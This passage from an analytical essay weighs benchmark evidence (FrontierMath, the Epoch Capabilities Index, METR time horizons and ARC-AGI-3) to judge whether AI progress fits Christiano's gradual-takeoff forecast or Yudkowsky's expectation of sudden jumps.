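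Progress in mathematics was faster. FrontierMath is a collection of problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, commissioned from mathematicians, and its hardest tier is meant to resemble research. When Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, scored 97.6% on a corrected version. So AI went from matching the best school pupils to nearly exhausting a set of research-style problems in fourteen months, which is not slow by most people's standards. The test covers only part of what research mathematicians do, because they also have to choose good questions.

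Christiano could fairly answer that fourteen months is slow compared with the days or hours of a fast takeoff. His 2018 calculation, based on the land speed record, implied that AI might go from an ordinary person's level to von Neumann's in less than a year. The results in mathematics are close to that estimate, but they don't fit the word he used in 2021 very well.

### The size of the step to reasoning models

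The forecasts so far concern particular products or tests. Detecting a jump in general capability requires a metric that covers many kinds of task. The Epoch Capabilities Index comes closest. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so a model's rank doesn't depend on one test. The scale has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023. The best score in June 2024 was 130.0, a gain of 4.2 points in fifteen months, or about 3.3 points a year. Then OpenAI introduced reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The early version, o1-preview, scored 135.9 in September 2024, and the full o1 scored 142.7 in December.

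If the earlier trend had continued, the best score would have been about 130.8 in September and about 131.6 in December. The preview version scored 5.1 points higher in September, or about a year and a half of progress at 3.3 points a year. In December, o1 scored 11.1 points above the trend, or more than three years of progress. AI Impacts would still not call this a large jump, since its list contains only jumps of more than ten years of progress. But three years of progress in six months is a clear break from the trend in a metric that the whole industry was trying to raise.

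The size of any speedup depends greatly on the baseline. Progress was unusually flat in the fifteen months after GPT-4, because GPT-4 had been a large advance and rivals spent much of that time catching up. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. That implies a rate of about 8 points a year over a longer earlier period.

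| Assumed trend | o1-preview ahead of trend | o1 ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points a year | 1.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 8 points a year | 6 months | 13 months |
| 15 points a year | under 2 months | 4 months |

The last row makes the gradual view look more accurate than it was. Its rate of 15 points a year includes the progress that reasoning models made possible, so nobody could have projected that rate in the summer of 2024. The top row has the opposite bias because it rests on two scores from a period of slow progress. A careful forecaster at the time would probably have used a rate near the middle row's and found that o1 arrived about a year early.

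The index kept rising quickly after o1, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Reasoning models seem to have made the index rise faster, as turbojets did for the speed of cars. If o1 had been a single jump, the index should have returned to its earlier rate of growth.

Rivals' reactions also bear on the argument from competition. OpenAI had a head start. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some OpenAI researchers were excited about an early version of the method, then called Q*. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, which made it harder to copy. Yet Google released a reasoning version of Gemini in December 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which came close to o1 in mathematics and coding. Anthropic followed in February.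 OpenAI had kept the method secret for perhaps a year, and the secret lasted about four months more once others could see that the method worked.

This fits Christiano's view of how a crowded industry responds to a new idea. Yudkowsky can point out that one idea moved the best score well above its recent trend despite the competition, and that four months would have been a long time if the idea had been more powerful.

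As with hacking, progress is so steep that AI Impacts' threshold is almost out of reach. At 15 points a year, a jump of more than ten years' progress would require a gain of over 150 points, and the total gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra is 41. If a single model gained another 41 points at once, AI Impacts' measure would count that as a jump of less than three years.

### How long a task AI can do

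A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how each model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at around four months.

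A faster doubling time can put AI years ahead of an old trend without any single jump. Doubling every 89 days gives about eight doublings in two years, which would take more than four years at the older rate. So by early 2026 the best models were more than two years ahead of the old trend, through a series of modest advances by several companies.

One of those advances was Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. Its horizon on the same measure was about 12 hours. That was one to four months ahead of a trend drawn through Opus 4.5, depending on the doubling time and on how much the correction lowered the older model's score. An ordinary user might well have found the difference dramatic, since the new model could handle tasks twice as long.

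METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and could say only that its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above that unreliable with its present tasks, because few of them take people much longer than 16 hours. When a model succeeds at most of the tasks, its estimated horizon lies beyond almost all of the data, and a few lucky or unlucky results could move it by many hours.

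From 2023 to early 2026, the time horizon was one of the best tools for telling a steep trend from a jump. It stopped working at about the level where a jump would matter most. Systems at that level can do days of work unaided, so they are the ones that might speed up AI research.

### A new test that leapt

ARC-AGI-3 looks like the sharpest break. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, released it in March 2026. The test puts a system in small interactive environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal. People can solve all of the environments. The best AI score at launch was 0.5%. By ARC Prize's figures, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

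A percentage score exaggerates change in the middle of its range and understates it near 0 and 100%. A model that goes from solving one environment in 10,000 to one in 200 solves 50 times as many, but its score is still close to zero. One way to correct for this is to use the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures. For those three scores, the odds were about 0.005 at the launch, 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September. They grew by a factor of about three a month over the first four months and a little under three a month over the next six weeks, while the score rose by about 7 points a month in the first period and 24 in the second.

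If the odds multiplied by 2.7 every month from the launch, the score would go 0.5%, 1.3%, 3.5%, 9%, 21%, 42%, 66%, 84%. It would seem almost flat for two or three months and then seem to shoot up. Three results from two companies are far too few to show that ability grew this steadily, but they do show that the leap in the score is no evidence of a leap in ability.

The software around a model also affects its score. Astra scored 62.7%, but on the same day it scored 99.9% when ARC Prize let it use features that OpenAI had designed to help it manage its memory during long tasks. Measured in odds, that difference is larger than all the progress since March. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models.

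New tests will keep showing what look like sudden jumps, because their designers choose problems that current systems fail. Scores on almost every such test start near zero, and on a successful test they end near 100%. AI Impacts' method can't measure the size of these jumps, because a new test has no earlier scores from which to work out a trend. To use a test like ARC-AGI-3 as evidence of sudden progress, someone would have to run older models on it and show that scores had not been improving at all from one model to the next.

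### Which results separate the two views

Rising benchmark scores are consistent with both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views, even where the rise has sped up, as in Epoch's index and METR's time horizons. Christiano expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, and Yudkowsky never denied that such graphs could look smooth until shortly before the end. Surprising new abilities are also weak evidence for either view, since Christiano allows for a steep curve and Yudkowsky does not predict which abilities will appear when.

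The size of the AI industry is better evidence, and it favours Christiano. The long period in which AI systems have been broad enough to be useful across much of office work but unable to run away also favours him, though less strongly. But the olympiad medal came well before Christiano thought likely, and o1 moved a heavily optimized metric about a year ahead of trend. Both are modest evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that new methods can still produce unexpected gains in a crowded field, though both were far smaller than the kind of jump he thinks will decide the matter.

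Growth in world output could still favor Christiano's or Yudkowsky's view before any final event. If AI came to do nearly all AI research while output was still growing at around 3% a year, Christiano's forecast of a four-year doubling of output would look very doubtful, even if every capability graph stayed smooth. Yudkowsky has agreed that AI raising growth to 10% a year would sound much more like Christiano's prediction coming true.

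Public measurements may become less useful for this purpose if companies hold back their best systems for longer, because outsiders will then see fewer, larger steps. In July 2025 OpenAI said that it would not release a model as good at mathematics as its olympiad system for many months, and in September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned model over safety concerns.
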